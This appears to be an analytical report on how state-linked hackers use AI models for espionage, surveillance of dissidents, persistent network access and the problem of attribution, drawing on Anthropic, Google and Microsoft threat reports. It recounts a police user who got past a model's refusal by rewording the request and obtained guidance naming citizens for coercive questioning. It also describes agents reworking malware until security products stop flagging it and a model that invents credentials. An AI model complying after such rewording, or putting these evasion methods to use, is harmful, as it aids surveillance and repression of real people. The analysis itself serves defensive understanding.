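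The Russian cases in Google's reports are less dramatic than GTG-20006. Google found two malware families, used against Ukrainian organisations, that were padded with harmless AI-written code to hide what they did. In one of them, this code checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. In February Google described UNC6418, a group it could not tie to any state. The group used Gemini to look for account details and email addresses, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those addresses. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector, which suggests a Russian interest but does not prove one.

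In the same February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that no state-backed group had yet gained a breakthrough capability from AI. Most cases from early 2026 fit that judgement, since they involve research and translation that a competent person could do without AI, but more slowly.

### Iranian work on individuals

Much of Iranian groups' AI use has gone into studying individual people. Analysts believe APT42, which Google now calls Calanque Ion, belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or situation that would get the target to respond. It also researched possible business partners to find a believable reason for contact. Ynet reported that by September the group had moved on to building attack infrastructure and looking for ways around companies' security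 software.

Anthropic found another Iran-linked user, GTG-30004, at an earlier stage of the same kind of work. The user started with a list of names and used an automated system to add information from public sources, producing profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, including both government employees and private individuals. Separately, the user worked on disguising malware. Anthropic doesn't say what the profiles were for, but they could have supported phishing, recruitment or physical attacks.

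Iranian agencies also monitor Iranians. Anthropic banned 16 accounts used by two units that it linked to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces and tracks as GTG-34007. One unit, based in Qom, built surveillance tools, including a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected the identities of social media users. The other used Claude to analyse 155,216 posts and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. Both units supplied data to a central system, where each person's file had a tab headed "action" and listed their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

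### Chinese surveillance with AI

Several Chinese operations in the same report relied mainly on social media, news and chat messages. In GTG-14010, a Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude used messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to build profiles that noted who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. It drafted approaches in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and, in the role of an expert adviser, assessed whether the deception was convincing. It declined several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

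GTG-14021 covers three accounts connected to local police and state security in China. The user of one account asked for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, as well as the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. The user of another was refused a weekly report on suppressing unrest, then reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning or monitoring of their movements.

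### The argument about analysts

Much of the discussion of AI and hacking is about skill. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) opens with the claim that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. A separate argument is about analysing stolen data. Intelligence services have long been able to collect more than they can read. If AI can read, translate and summarise the rest, the shortage of analysts will no longer limit them, and they will spy on more people, including some they used to consider too unimportant.

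Intelligence services have been short of analysts, at least in the past. On 10 September 2001 the US National Security Agency intercepted two messages that hinted at an event the next day, but it did not translate them until 12 September. The Russian, Chinese and Iranian services keep the extent of any shortage today secret, but they steal so much data that they probably have one.

GTG-20006 took several hundred gigabytes of data. If an email and its attachments take up 100 kilobytes, 100 gigabytes holds a million emails. An analyst reading one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need a little over eight years to read them all.

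Analysts have used keyword searches for decades, and a search for the name of a weapon quickly narrows down a million emails. AI should therefore be compared with keyword search, and its advantage is clearest where no keyword exists, as when analysts are looking for a man in Syria who is losing faith in his commander.

### How good the analysis has to be

Suppose 500 of a million emails matter, and an AI model flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The analyst receives about 10,450 emails, of which 450 are useful, and needs about 22 working days to read them. The model misses 50 important emails, but an analyst who spent the same 22 days reading emails at random would find only about five. The model can therefore be very useful despite making about 10,000 errors, provided a person reads what it selects.

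Fabrication is a worse problem than false alarms. In the GTG-1002 operation, Claude invented credentials and exaggerated discoveries. An intruder quickly finds out that a password is false because it doesn't work. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a criminal exploit, almost certainly written with AI, that contained an invented severity score, but the error did no harm because the code still worked. To detect a false sentence in a summary of a diplomat's mail, an analyst would have to open the original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

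GTG-17003, who claimed to lead a three-person team writing for restricted publications in China, used Claude to study foreign microwave weapons from public sources and ranked those sources by credibility. The user also asked Claude for probabilities when trying to identify one weapon's key component and its supplier. A probability from a language model can make a guess look like a measurement, and it is unclear whether readers of the finished briefings would have recognized it as a guess.

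Other users deliberately made their intelligence reports less reliable. GTG-14020, who compiled dossiers on religious figures, told Claude to take "China's standpoint". GTG-14022, whom Anthropic believes to be a contractor for the Chinese government, had it rewrite critical foreign reporting to follow fixed wording rules. In a Russian state-media operation, the user ordered Claude to remove its warnings that some claims were unverified. These instructions suited propaganda or an official's expectations. Used as intelligence, the results would mostly confirm what superiors already believed, though Claude would produce them much faster than before.

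The documented volumes also vary more than the argument implies.

| Group | Material that Claude processed | What the group got |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data | Organised files |
| GTG-34007 | 155,216 social media posts | 39 accounts to monitor |
| GTG-14010 | Messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Profiles of possible recruits |
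| GTG-14022 | 15 to more than 30 news articles a day | Briefings scored by political sensitivity |

GTG-14022 used AI to do a junior employee's routine work. One person can read 30 news articles in a day, so the main gain was probably a correctly formatted briefing every morning.

### More targets or fewer staff

A government that needs fewer analysts can spy on more people or cut its costs. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit for religious affairs shrank from many teams to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. This is the strongest evidence that AI reduces the need for analysts, and it shows both outcomes. The case study of GTG-14020 describes one operator running four lines of work, with targets ranging from Catholic cardinals and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church to private citizens. It doesn't include the number of investigations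 the old teams produced, so the increase could be large or small.

Most of the evidence has the same gap. One of the Iranian units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, but nothing ties that number to its use of Claude. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they are a poor sample for estimating how much spying has grown. It also noted that nearly all the surveillance operations targeted communities that these governments have always watched. States spied on ordinary people long before AI. East Germany's Stasi did so with about 90,000 employees and even more informants, and AI lets governments without such a large workforce attempt the same.

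Mali has far smaller means than any of the four states, but a single consultant used Claude to build its intelligence service a platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards, roughly one for every inhabitant. The platform can write a dossier on any phone number, and at the consultant's request this no longer requires a warrant. The platform uses AI models that run on the service's own machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

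Each additional break-in increases the risk of discovery. An intelligence service with undetected access to a foreign ministry might therefore have good reason to leave a regional tax office alone, even if AI tools made it easy to break into. Vapor Panda, which was caught after targeting more than 200 organisations, seems to be one of the groups that accept this risk.

### Who sets the priorities

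People still choose most of the targets and review the results. MSSP Alert's *Google*, a news story that also covers GTG-1002, reports four to six human decisions per hacking attempt. At that rate, 30 targets would need 120 to 180 decisions, and 200 would need up to 1,200. An organisation can manage that, but the work grows with the number of targets, so the people making these decisions could replace analysts as the limit.

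This check is weaker in surveillance. The Iranian unit chose to look for opposition accounts, but Claude picked the 39 accounts. Chinese users had it score posts for sensitivity and suggest people for "control". In this kind of work, a person sets the category and the model identifies the targets, so the number of targets can grow without more human decisions.

How the output is used may matter as much as who chose the targets. A foreign minister can read only a few briefings a day, so in espionage for policy, AI analysis should improve the selection of material more than it increases the amount anyone uses. A police force can act on a long list of names by dividing it among many local offices. A mistake also does the police little harm. If one of the ten citizens in the Chinese police guidance was there because Claude had misread a post, the police would lose an afternoon, but that person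 might face coercive questioning.

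## Persistent access

Intelligence services usually want continuing access to a target. A ministry writes new letters every week, so a group that has copied its mail usually leaves itself a way back in. This can be as simple as an administrator's password that nobody changes, or an extra rule in a router's settings. Careful groups keep several, so that losing one doesn't shut them out.

Security companies often use "persistent access" to mean only the technical step of creating a way back into a system, even if the owner finds it the same day. Microsoft's estimate of minutes for ARTEX refers to that step. It doesn't cover how long the access lasts, which usually matters more to a state.

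### Four reasons to keep a foothold

Continued spying is probably the most common reason for keeping access. The access yields intelligence a little at a time, but the group has to keep using it, and each use creates traffic that somebody may notice.

Pre-positioned access is useful once, if at all. The group gains nothing by using the access before the crisis it is meant for, so the group does as little as possible until then.

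Hackers can also use a foothold at a supplier to reach its customers, as those who broke into ConnectWise evidently hoped to do. In a cybercrime case, Anthropic found that a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters had broken into a software company and then taken data from thousands of organisations that used its product.

Other groups sell access or hand it over. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the security firm's yearly review of break-ins it has investigated, describes intruders who pass access to a victim to a second group, sometimes in under 30 seconds. Groups that sell access only need to keep it until the buyer takes over. GTG-1002 apparently also passed access to other teams, but without selling it.

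A government can order sabotage through access that its spies have used for years, without changing the foothold.

### Why spying and preparation for sabotage look alike

To shut down a town's water pumps, an intruder has to know which computer controls them, have an account that can log in to it, and understand how the operators work. A spy studying how the town would cope in a war needs much of the same information, so the two operations may differ only in the last command, the one that shuts down the pumps.

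A destructive program on the victim's network would show that the intruder planned sabotage, but a careful group has good reason not to install one until it needs it. Investigators therefore have to infer the intruder's intent from the choice of victim, how far the intruder moved towards the machinery, and what the intruder left alone.

In a crisis, officials may have only hours to judge whether an intruder is spying or starting an attack. Suppose that during a standoff over Taiwan, an American port finds a Chinese group's account on the network that serves its cranes. If officials wrongly treat the account as spying, they may lose the port just when they need it, and if they wrongly treat it as the start of an attack, they may retaliate for one that was never going to happen. Deleting the account is also risky, because it would alert the group, which may then use its other footholds before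 it loses them.

The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this problem the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book of that name. A state may break into a rival's networks just to get early warning of an attack, but the rival sees an intruder in its systems and has to prepare for the worst.

### Volt Typhoon

The best-known case of suspected pre-positioning involves a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. The United States and its allies described the group's presence in American infrastructure in May 2023. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that they had confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. These were on the American mainland and in territories such as Guam,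 which has large US military bases. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

According to the agencies, Volt Typhoon first studies an organisation's network, security and key IT staff. It tends to get in through equipment at the edge of the network, such as routers and firewalls, and then looks for an administrator's account. It uses that account to copy the database of everybody's scrambled passwords, which it can try to unscramble elsewhere.

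After that, the group mostly just returns from time to time, often over several years, to check that its access still works and to copy the passwords again, because old ones expire. It probably copied one victim's password database from three servers over four years, and it copied another victim's twice in nine months. It seldom uses malware. Its operators type commands by hand, using the same tools as the victim's administrators, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to stand out.

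The US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. They gave several reasons, which are not equally strong:

- The victims were an odd choice for a spy. Some were small organisations with weak security, although they provided critical services to larger ones or to important places.
- The group went quiet after stealing passwords, and security companies that investigated saw it explore networks without taking data away.
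- It moved towards the machinery. Its operators tried equipment makers' default passwords, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second.

Volt Typhoon selectively deletes logs and uses ordinary tools, so it might steal data without leaving a record. The lack of observed theft is therefore weaker evidence of planned disruption than it seems. The strongest reason to suspect such a plan is the group's movement towards control systems, as a spy has little to gain from testing the default password on a water utility's equipment. OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported that John Hultquist, then at Mandiant, drew the same inference from the targeting. The site also noted that the activity exposed up to then still amounted to espionage. Nobody has publicly tied an outage to Volt Typhoon.

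Later findings mostly support the agencies, though in one case the group, which had been thought to take nothing, did steal data. In March 2025 the industrial security firm Dragos described an intrusion at a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the group had stayed for more than 300 days and stolen data about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. This counts as intelligence collection, but the data would be most useful to somebody planning to interfere with the grid.

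The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials linked the hacking of American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. Most of the Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning. China publicly denies any involvement. If the Americans were right, the footholds may also have served as a threat, which would give China a reason to let the United States know about some of them.

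No public evidence shows that the hackers used AI-driven tools in these intrusions. The oldest footholds date from 2019 or earlier, before language models could do such work, and the agencies described human operators working manually. Industry researchers saw operators adjust and repeat the same commands, as if they were experimenting.

### Salt Typhoon

Unlike Volt Typhoon's victims, which had little worth stealing, telephone companies carry the calls and messages of millions of people. Greig wrote that the telecom break-ins of 2024 allegedly gave Salt Typhoon access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and several leading Democrats.

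The main official account is NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 13 countries issued together and CISA (2025) published on 27 August. The agencies date the hacking to at least 2021. They link it to several Chinese entities and name three companies that sell cyber services to units of the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security. They avoid the name Salt Typhoon for the hackers because the activity they saw only partly overlaps with what security companies track under that name.

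The hackers concentrated on routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. They often changed a router's settings so that it would keep admitting them, and some of the changes made their connections appear in the logs as coming from inside the network. A carrier's routers have trusted links to other carriers and to customers, and the hackers used these to get into other networks. The agencies had seen them exploit only publicly known flaws, though investigators still had a serious gap in their knowledge of how the hackers first got into many networks.

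Routers suit intruders who want long-term access because they run for years without attention and usually can't run the security software that watches office computers. Mandiant cited this lack of monitoring as one reason some intruders stay hidden longer. Across the break-ins it investigated in 2025, the median time before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, mainly because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. Mandiant did not attribute the rise to AI, and a median is a poor guide to the few intruders who stay for years. Cisco, which makes routers, reported in February 2025 that Salt Typhoon had kept access for over three years in one case.

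The agencies believe the stolen data lets Chinese intelligence identify and track people's communications and movements around the world. The hackers also broke into hotel and transport companies, whose records would show where a person slept and travelled. This looks much more like spying than Volt Typhoon's work at water utilities. But someone who can rewrite a carrier's router settings could presumably also cut off its customers, so the official interpretation of this as spying rests on how the hackers have used their access.

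A case that came to light in July 2025 is harder to classify as spying or preparation for an attack. According to a US Department of Homeland Security memo, Salt Typhoon was inside one state's Army National Guard network from March to December 2024. It collected details of the network and its traffic with the Guard in every other state. The material would be useful for spying on the Guard. Because Guard units help some states respond to cyberattacks, it would also be useful for keeping them busy during a larger attack.

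| | Volt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Energy, water, transport, communications | Telecommunications, also government, hotels, transport |
| Earliest activity in the official accounts | 2019 or earlier | 2021 or earlier |
| Main way of keeping access | Valid accounts, with passwords stolen again over time | Altered routers |
| Official view of the purpose | Pre-positioning | Espionage |
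| Public evidence of AI-driven tools | None | ARTEX in 2026, with no link to the telecom footholds |

Salt Typhoon now uses ARTEX, but all the uses Microsoft listed are for breaking into networks. The framework was released too late to have been used in the break-ins that made the group notorious, and nobody has publicly described Salt Typhoon using AI to keep access to a network.

### Where AI has helped to keep access

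The clearest case is GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that stole mail and drone files. Espionage groups traditionally build a set of tools and use it until security companies learn to recognise it. They then have to build another, which takes skilled work.

GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to flag its malware and to keep changing the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic also found programs that froze security updates on a victim's computer so that it would not receive newer detection rules. In cloud accounts, the group relied on scheduled renewal of stolen access and on devices it had registered. Cloud services tend to treat sign-ins from registered devices as less suspicious.

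Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden of detection from the attacker back to the defender, and that capable attackers could now evade traditional detection faster than defenders can build it, "at least in theory". That qualification matters because the argument concerns static detection, which recognises known files, whereas a security team can notice an administrator logging in from the wrong country without recognising any file. Anthropic did not publish how long the group kept access to any one network, so the duration can't be compared with Volt Typhoon's five years.

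Anthropic reported an earlier case in August 2025, in which a Chinese hacker or group had used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese infrastructure. The attacker may not have kept access to any one system for that whole time. Claude served as an adviser and programmer for 12 of the 14 goals in MITRE's catalogue. It wrote scanning tools, improved attacks on passwords and helped plan how to spread from one machine to the next, but people evidently ran the operation.

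Anthropic's two accounts of the result also differ. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that the hackers had apparently compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems, but in its post introducing the report it called the telecom part "an attempt". Both accounts allow for some success, but neither is good evidence of lasting access. Anthropic thought the hackers' purpose was probably intelligence collection.

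In February 2026 the security firm ESET described PromptSpy, Android malware that used a language model to keep itself running. It sent Google's Gemini a description of what was on the screen, and Gemini returned the steps that would keep the app from being closed. Menus differ between phones, so a fixed script would often fail where the model could adapt. ESET thought the motive was financial. It had not seen the malware on its customers' phones, so PromptSpy may only have been an experiment.

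AI can also give a group more tools to fall back on. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) discussed research by the security firm Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that was using AI to expand its malware. Bitdefender described seven families of remote access tools, which let an intruder control a computer from elsewhere. A victim who finds one and searches for copies of it may miss the other six.

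### The case for autonomous tools

Maintaining access seems well suited to automation because the work is repetitive and goes on for years. How much labour AI would save depends on which tasks take the most time.

Suppose a group has 200 footholds and spends half an hour a month checking each one. That is 100 hours a month, less than one person's job, and an ordinary scheduled program could do most of it. Repairs take more time. If one foothold in ten breaks each month, because a password changed or a security product caught a tool, and each repair takes a skilled person two days, the group needs 320 hours a month, or two full-time specialists. An AI agent that could do the repairs would free both of them. A large intelligence service would hardly notice the difference, but a small contractor might be able to keep access to several times as many networks.

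GTG-20006 shows that AI can take over some of this repair work, but rebuilding a tool doesn't restore access. When a security product catches malware on a ministry's computer, the ministry learns that somebody broke in and may start to look for anything else the intruders left. The agents may then have no way to deliver a new version, even if they have it ready the same day.

Volt Typhoon would gain even less from such a system, because it uses hardly any malware that a security product could catch. Its access depends on valid passwords and on nobody looking closely. AI might help it understand an unfamiliar control system or decide which victims to revisit, but the group can do both on its own computers.

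### Noise and restraint

The main objection is that AI agents are easy to notice. According to Otto, Google's analysts found that the recent tools favor speed over stealth and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. Greig, reporting Microsoft's findings, writes that ARTEX does nothing by default to hide its activity. It sends many kinds of request in a short time, retries variations, and often produces a large volume of odd traffic from a single source. Attackers can change the addresses they connect from, but the pace of the requests still makes them detectable.

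Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive hacking company Twenty, described the drawbacks in similar terms: "You're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Lin sells hacking capabilities to governments, so he has a commercial interest in how people compare such tools, but his view agrees with Microsoft's and Google's.

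Volt Typhoon succeeded through restraint. An agent that tries every password it finds on every machine it can reach, as Claude did in the Thai intrusion, does nearly the opposite. Errors would also do more damage to a long operation. Claude's invented credentials only wasted GTG-1002's time, but older industrial controllers can crash when a program scans them. One unexplained outage could end years of work, and during a crisis it could look like the start of an attack.

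However, the noise depends partly on how the agent is set up. An operator could slow it down and limit it to office hours, which would sacrifice speed but still save labour. GTG-20006 clearly cared about staying hidden, as its handling of victims' WhatsApp accounts shows. The noise also depends on where the agent works, since agents that rebuild malware on the attacker's own computers make none on the victim's network.

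Hackers can still be visible to the company that provides their AI model. GTG-20006 relied on Claude, so Anthropic could eventually read how it maintained its access and shut down its use of Claude. A group that wants to keep its access for five years would take a considerable risk by leaving records with an American company throughout. It could instead run an open model in victims' clouds, as UNC6508 seems to have done, but a large model takes a lot of computing, and a victim may notice the higher bill.

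The recent breaches of US agencies fit the objection fairly well. Officials now think that hackers with ties to China most likely used ARTEX to break into systems that the CIA and other agencies use. Some officials and experts also connect such hackers to breaches of the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Department of Agriculture, Constantin wrote. Officials thought AI had probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. News of the first breaches came out on 24 November, four months after ARTEX appeared, so any foothold the hackers had gained with it was at most four months old by then. It isn't clear how much damage they did.

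This comparison makes the sceptics' case look stronger than it is. People find the noisy intrusions, so a quiet agent in a router would not be in any report yet. Volt Typhoon had been in some networks for years before anyone described it. Capable agents have been available for less than two years, so no foothold that depended on them from the start could be five years old yet, however well they worked.

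AI's bigger effect on spying may be to make long-term access less necessary. Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew of them, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count covers all attackers and does not separate out those who used AI. Still, if such flaws become this plentiful, a spy who loses access to a ministry's network can break in again a few weeks later and copy the mail that has built up, so avoiding detection matters less.

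A saboteur needs access that works on one particular day, probably in the middle of a crisis, when defenders are watching closely and may already have disconnected their control systems from the internet. On that day, a foothold set up by hand years earlier and barely touched since is more useful than an AI agent that still has to find a way in.

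## Deciding whether an operation serves a state

A company can delete an intruder's account from its network without knowing whose it was, but a government has to know who was responsible before it expels diplomats or imposes sanctions. Attribution means judging who carried out an operation and for whom, and these two questions need different evidence. Traces on a network can tie several break-ins to one group, and sometimes to an individual operator, but they seldom reveal who ordered or paid for the operation.

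### The clues and what AI does to them

Intruders need servers and web addresses, and busy groups reuse them, so one known server can lead analysts to the next operation. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Hunt.io were investigating servers that controlled malware called TencShell when they found an unprotected folder of victims' source code, attack scripts and logs, as described in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026). They relied on another firm, Cato, to link the malware to China. Cato had only suspected a Chinese origin a month earlier, and TencShell was built from an open-source program that anyone can adapt.

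AI makes infrastructure easier to replace. GTG-20006's agents chose, registered and set up web addresses for the group, which gave it less reason to reuse old ones. But agent frameworks keep detailed records, and operators repeatedly leave the servers that store them exposed. CrowdStrike, Google and Hunt.io each learned more from an exposed server than they could have from a list of addresses.

Stolen AI accounts cause a newer problem because the thief's activity appears under the legitimate customer's name. Anthropic lists this "cover" among the benefits to the thief. A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen access keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own.

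Custom malware used to be one of the better clues, since a group rarely shares code it has spent months writing, but it could always be forged. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that imitated North Korean code, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. AI makes forgery less necessary, because one group's samples may have little in common if agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognises it, and different groups' samples may be nearly identical if they download the same framework.

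Spelling mistakes and comments in code have given many hackers away by revealing their language. An AI model can now write fluent Korean for a hacker who speaks none, or Persian code comments for a hacker in Minsk. But the hacker still has to instruct the model, and will usually do so in the language they know best. An AI company, or anyone else who recovers the instructions, may therefore have better language evidence than investigators had before.

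An operation's working hours are now less useful evidence, because a scheduled agent runs through the night and on public holidays. Analysts can still look at when a person gives instructions or reads the results, if they can tell that activity apart from the agent's.

The choice of targets is often the best clue to the sponsor. CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* describes how UNC6508, the group that hid AI models in victims' cloud systems, had since 2023 stolen data on medicine, military matters, cybersecurity and foreign policy. A criminal would probably struggle to sell that mixture. Target choice is weaker evidence when attackers lose almost nothing by failing, since they can then try many more targets, and a list of 200 organisations involves less deliberate choice than a list of five. A group's actions after it gets in, such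 as whose mailbox it opens, may be more informative than its choice of targets.

Governments also have intelligence sources that companies lack, such as intercepted messages and informants. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence officers had got into a security camera by the room where the Russian group Cozy Bear worked, and could see who came and went. Such footage can identify hackers whether or not they use AI. Leaks can be nearly as useful, and SpyCloud's *State Secrets for Sale* (2025) studied several from Chinese hack-for-hire companies. Governments can seldom show evidence from their own sources without losing those sources, so outsiders have to take many official attributions on trust.

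### Whether skill still identifies a state

Investigators have long treated a highly skilled operation as a sign that a state is behind it. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible. It had seen an activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustain campaigns against many victims, which would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

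In the GTG-50029 case, one person, with Claude's help, found and used an undocumented weakness in WordPress, the software behind many websites, to create administrator accounts on at least four sites. The same person took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform, and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the intruder back in. An analyst who saw only this skill and these political targets might well have suspected an intelligence service, but Anthropic classes the user as a hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause.

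AI may have changed less than Anthropic implies. Skill was already a poor guide to whether an operation serves a state. Volt Typhoon, which the United States considers one of its most serious state threats, mostly logs in with valid passwords and uses the victim's own tools. Companies that lose data also have a motive to call the thief sophisticated. Anthropic's hand-picked cases can show that a lone hacker is now able to look like a state, but not how often this happens.

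AI also improves some hacking skills more than others. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran an impressive automated search for passwords across 1.8 million Android apps, but exposed the address of their own server and uploaded material to a public site from inside a victim's network. GTG-20006, by contrast, stopped WhatsApp from showing that it had read its victims' messages. Such patience and care are still some evidence of who is behind an operation. Anthropic's assessment of GTG-20006 relied partly on the group's methods, which it judged consistent with Russian state espionage.

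If AI helps more attackers carry out skilled intrusions, skill becomes weaker evidence of state involvement, though it can still be useful. In an invented example, suppose states carry out 100 of every 1,000 serious intrusions, and that before AI, 60% of the state intrusions and 5% of the others reach a certain level of skill. A skilled intrusion then has a 57% chance of being a state's (60 of 105). If AI raises the shares to 80% and 40%, that chance falls to 18% (80 of 440). This is still higher than the 10% an analyst would start with, but too low to justify expelling a diplomat.

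### GTG-10007

The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 is harder to classify than GTG-20006 because only some of its work looks like a state's. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation but does not name a ministry or company behind it.

Its members probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing at a university in the province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

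The group targeted about fifty organisations in fields such as education, retail, energy and finance, as well as government agencies in several countries. It copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company. It got into a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them, and it took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its agents also found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment, all previously unknown, in a single month.

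Meanwhile, the thirteen scheduled agents gathered published military doctrine, regional defence news and policy documents, and digests of the material went to a portal.

| What the group did | Why it suggests a state | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Collected foreign military and policy material | Few private customers want it | A research firm's product, or a student's demonstration project |
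| Sent digests to a portal | Somebody other than the authors was probably meant to read them | Colleagues or paying subscribers |
| Scanned foreign government and diplomatic networks | These are ordinary intelligence targets | The software added new targets after each round by itself |
| Looked for flaws in security products around the clock | Intelligence services need such flaws | Flaws also sell well and impress employers |
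| Included undergraduates | Chinese intelligence has recruited through universities | Students also hack for practice or money |
| Did its hands-on work only against victims in China | Domestic security agencies watch people in China | Crime, practice, or a test that somebody had authorised |

The collection platform is the best evidence that the operation serves a state. It ran unattended for long periods, and its chosen subjects match what a Chinese intelligence analyst would want to read. The members' age and job-hunting are weaker evidence against a state link than they might seem. In 2021 US prosecutors alleged that staff at Chinese universities had helped the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, find hackers and linguists for a front company in Hainan. A student looking for work at a security company is the kind of person such a front company would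 hire.

The break-ins at Chinese organisations are hard to reconcile with this account. A group that spies on foreigners for the state has no evident reason to break into a Chinese retailer, and a school-age child's records are more useful to a fraudster than to the police. Chinese authorities organise exercises in which teams attack domestic organisations to test them, which might explain the retailer, but Anthropic treats the Chinese organisations as victims.

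Anthropic also writes that the hands-on work was "exclusively" against domestic victims, which seems to conflict with the taking of citizens' records from Southeast Asia. Both can be true if agents took those records without a person directing each step. In that case, the members worked on the victims in China themselves and left the foreign governments, which look most like a state's targets, to the software.

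Another operation showed the same pattern as GTG-10007. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes someone who targeted Indonesia's foreign ministry, the historical archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party and industrial computers in Vietnam. The most extensive break-in was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, which an officer of the Chinese state would not normally have a reason to attack.

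The most likely explanation for GTG-10007 is that its members worked for a contractor, or hoped to, and that the collection platform had a state customer or was meant to attract one. The domestic break-ins look more like practice or private gain, so a single label for the whole group would hide the difference.

### The breaches of US agencies

In late November 2026, news emerged of intrusions into three US government systems. On 20 November, the Agriculture Department confirmed that a cyber threat had forced its farm payment applications offline. The same day, CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its National Crime Information Center, the database through which American police forces share information about suspects. President Trump seemed to confirm the breach the next day, telling Fox News that it was "not good".

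The *New York Times* reported the third intrusion on 24 November, in an article that also appeared as The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Intruders had got into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence. The breach also affected ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* referred to "classified" systems in its headline, but the Reuters story beneath it did not call them classified. The people who spoke to the *Times* said that no classified material was in danger, and one of them said the agencies had resolved the problem.

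Unclassified systems can still hold information worth stealing, such as data that the agencies bought from commercial vendors, which may reveal a lot when analysts combine it with other material. Records of the analysts' searches would also show a rival service what interests the CIA, though nobody has reported that the intruders got those records.

#### From "some initial signs" to "quite confident"

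On 24 November investigators did not know who was responsible, though some early signs, including the use of ARTEX, suggested China. By 4 December, when the *Times* published a second article, officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the system that the CIA uses, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Officials and outside experts said only that such hackers had "likely" breached the FBI database. Constantin reports the same weaker judgement for the Agriculture Department.

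YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) reports that the officials cited three kinds of evidence: the use of ARTEX, other forensic details and the choice of targets. They didn't publish the forensic details, which may be the most important evidence. Some targets support a Chinese link better than others. An intelligence service would like to see inside a system that American spies use, and it could search a police database for its own agents' names. It would have a much less obvious reason to target software used to pay farmers.

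SpyCloud, a Texas security company, gave the *Times* research on a server the hackers appeared to be renting. Activity on the server matched the working day in China. This is useful evidence, but China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. Cambodia, where YAC News places one of the criminal gangs that use ARTEX, is an hour behind, so a gang there that started work at eight would start at the same moment as a Beijing office that opened at nine.

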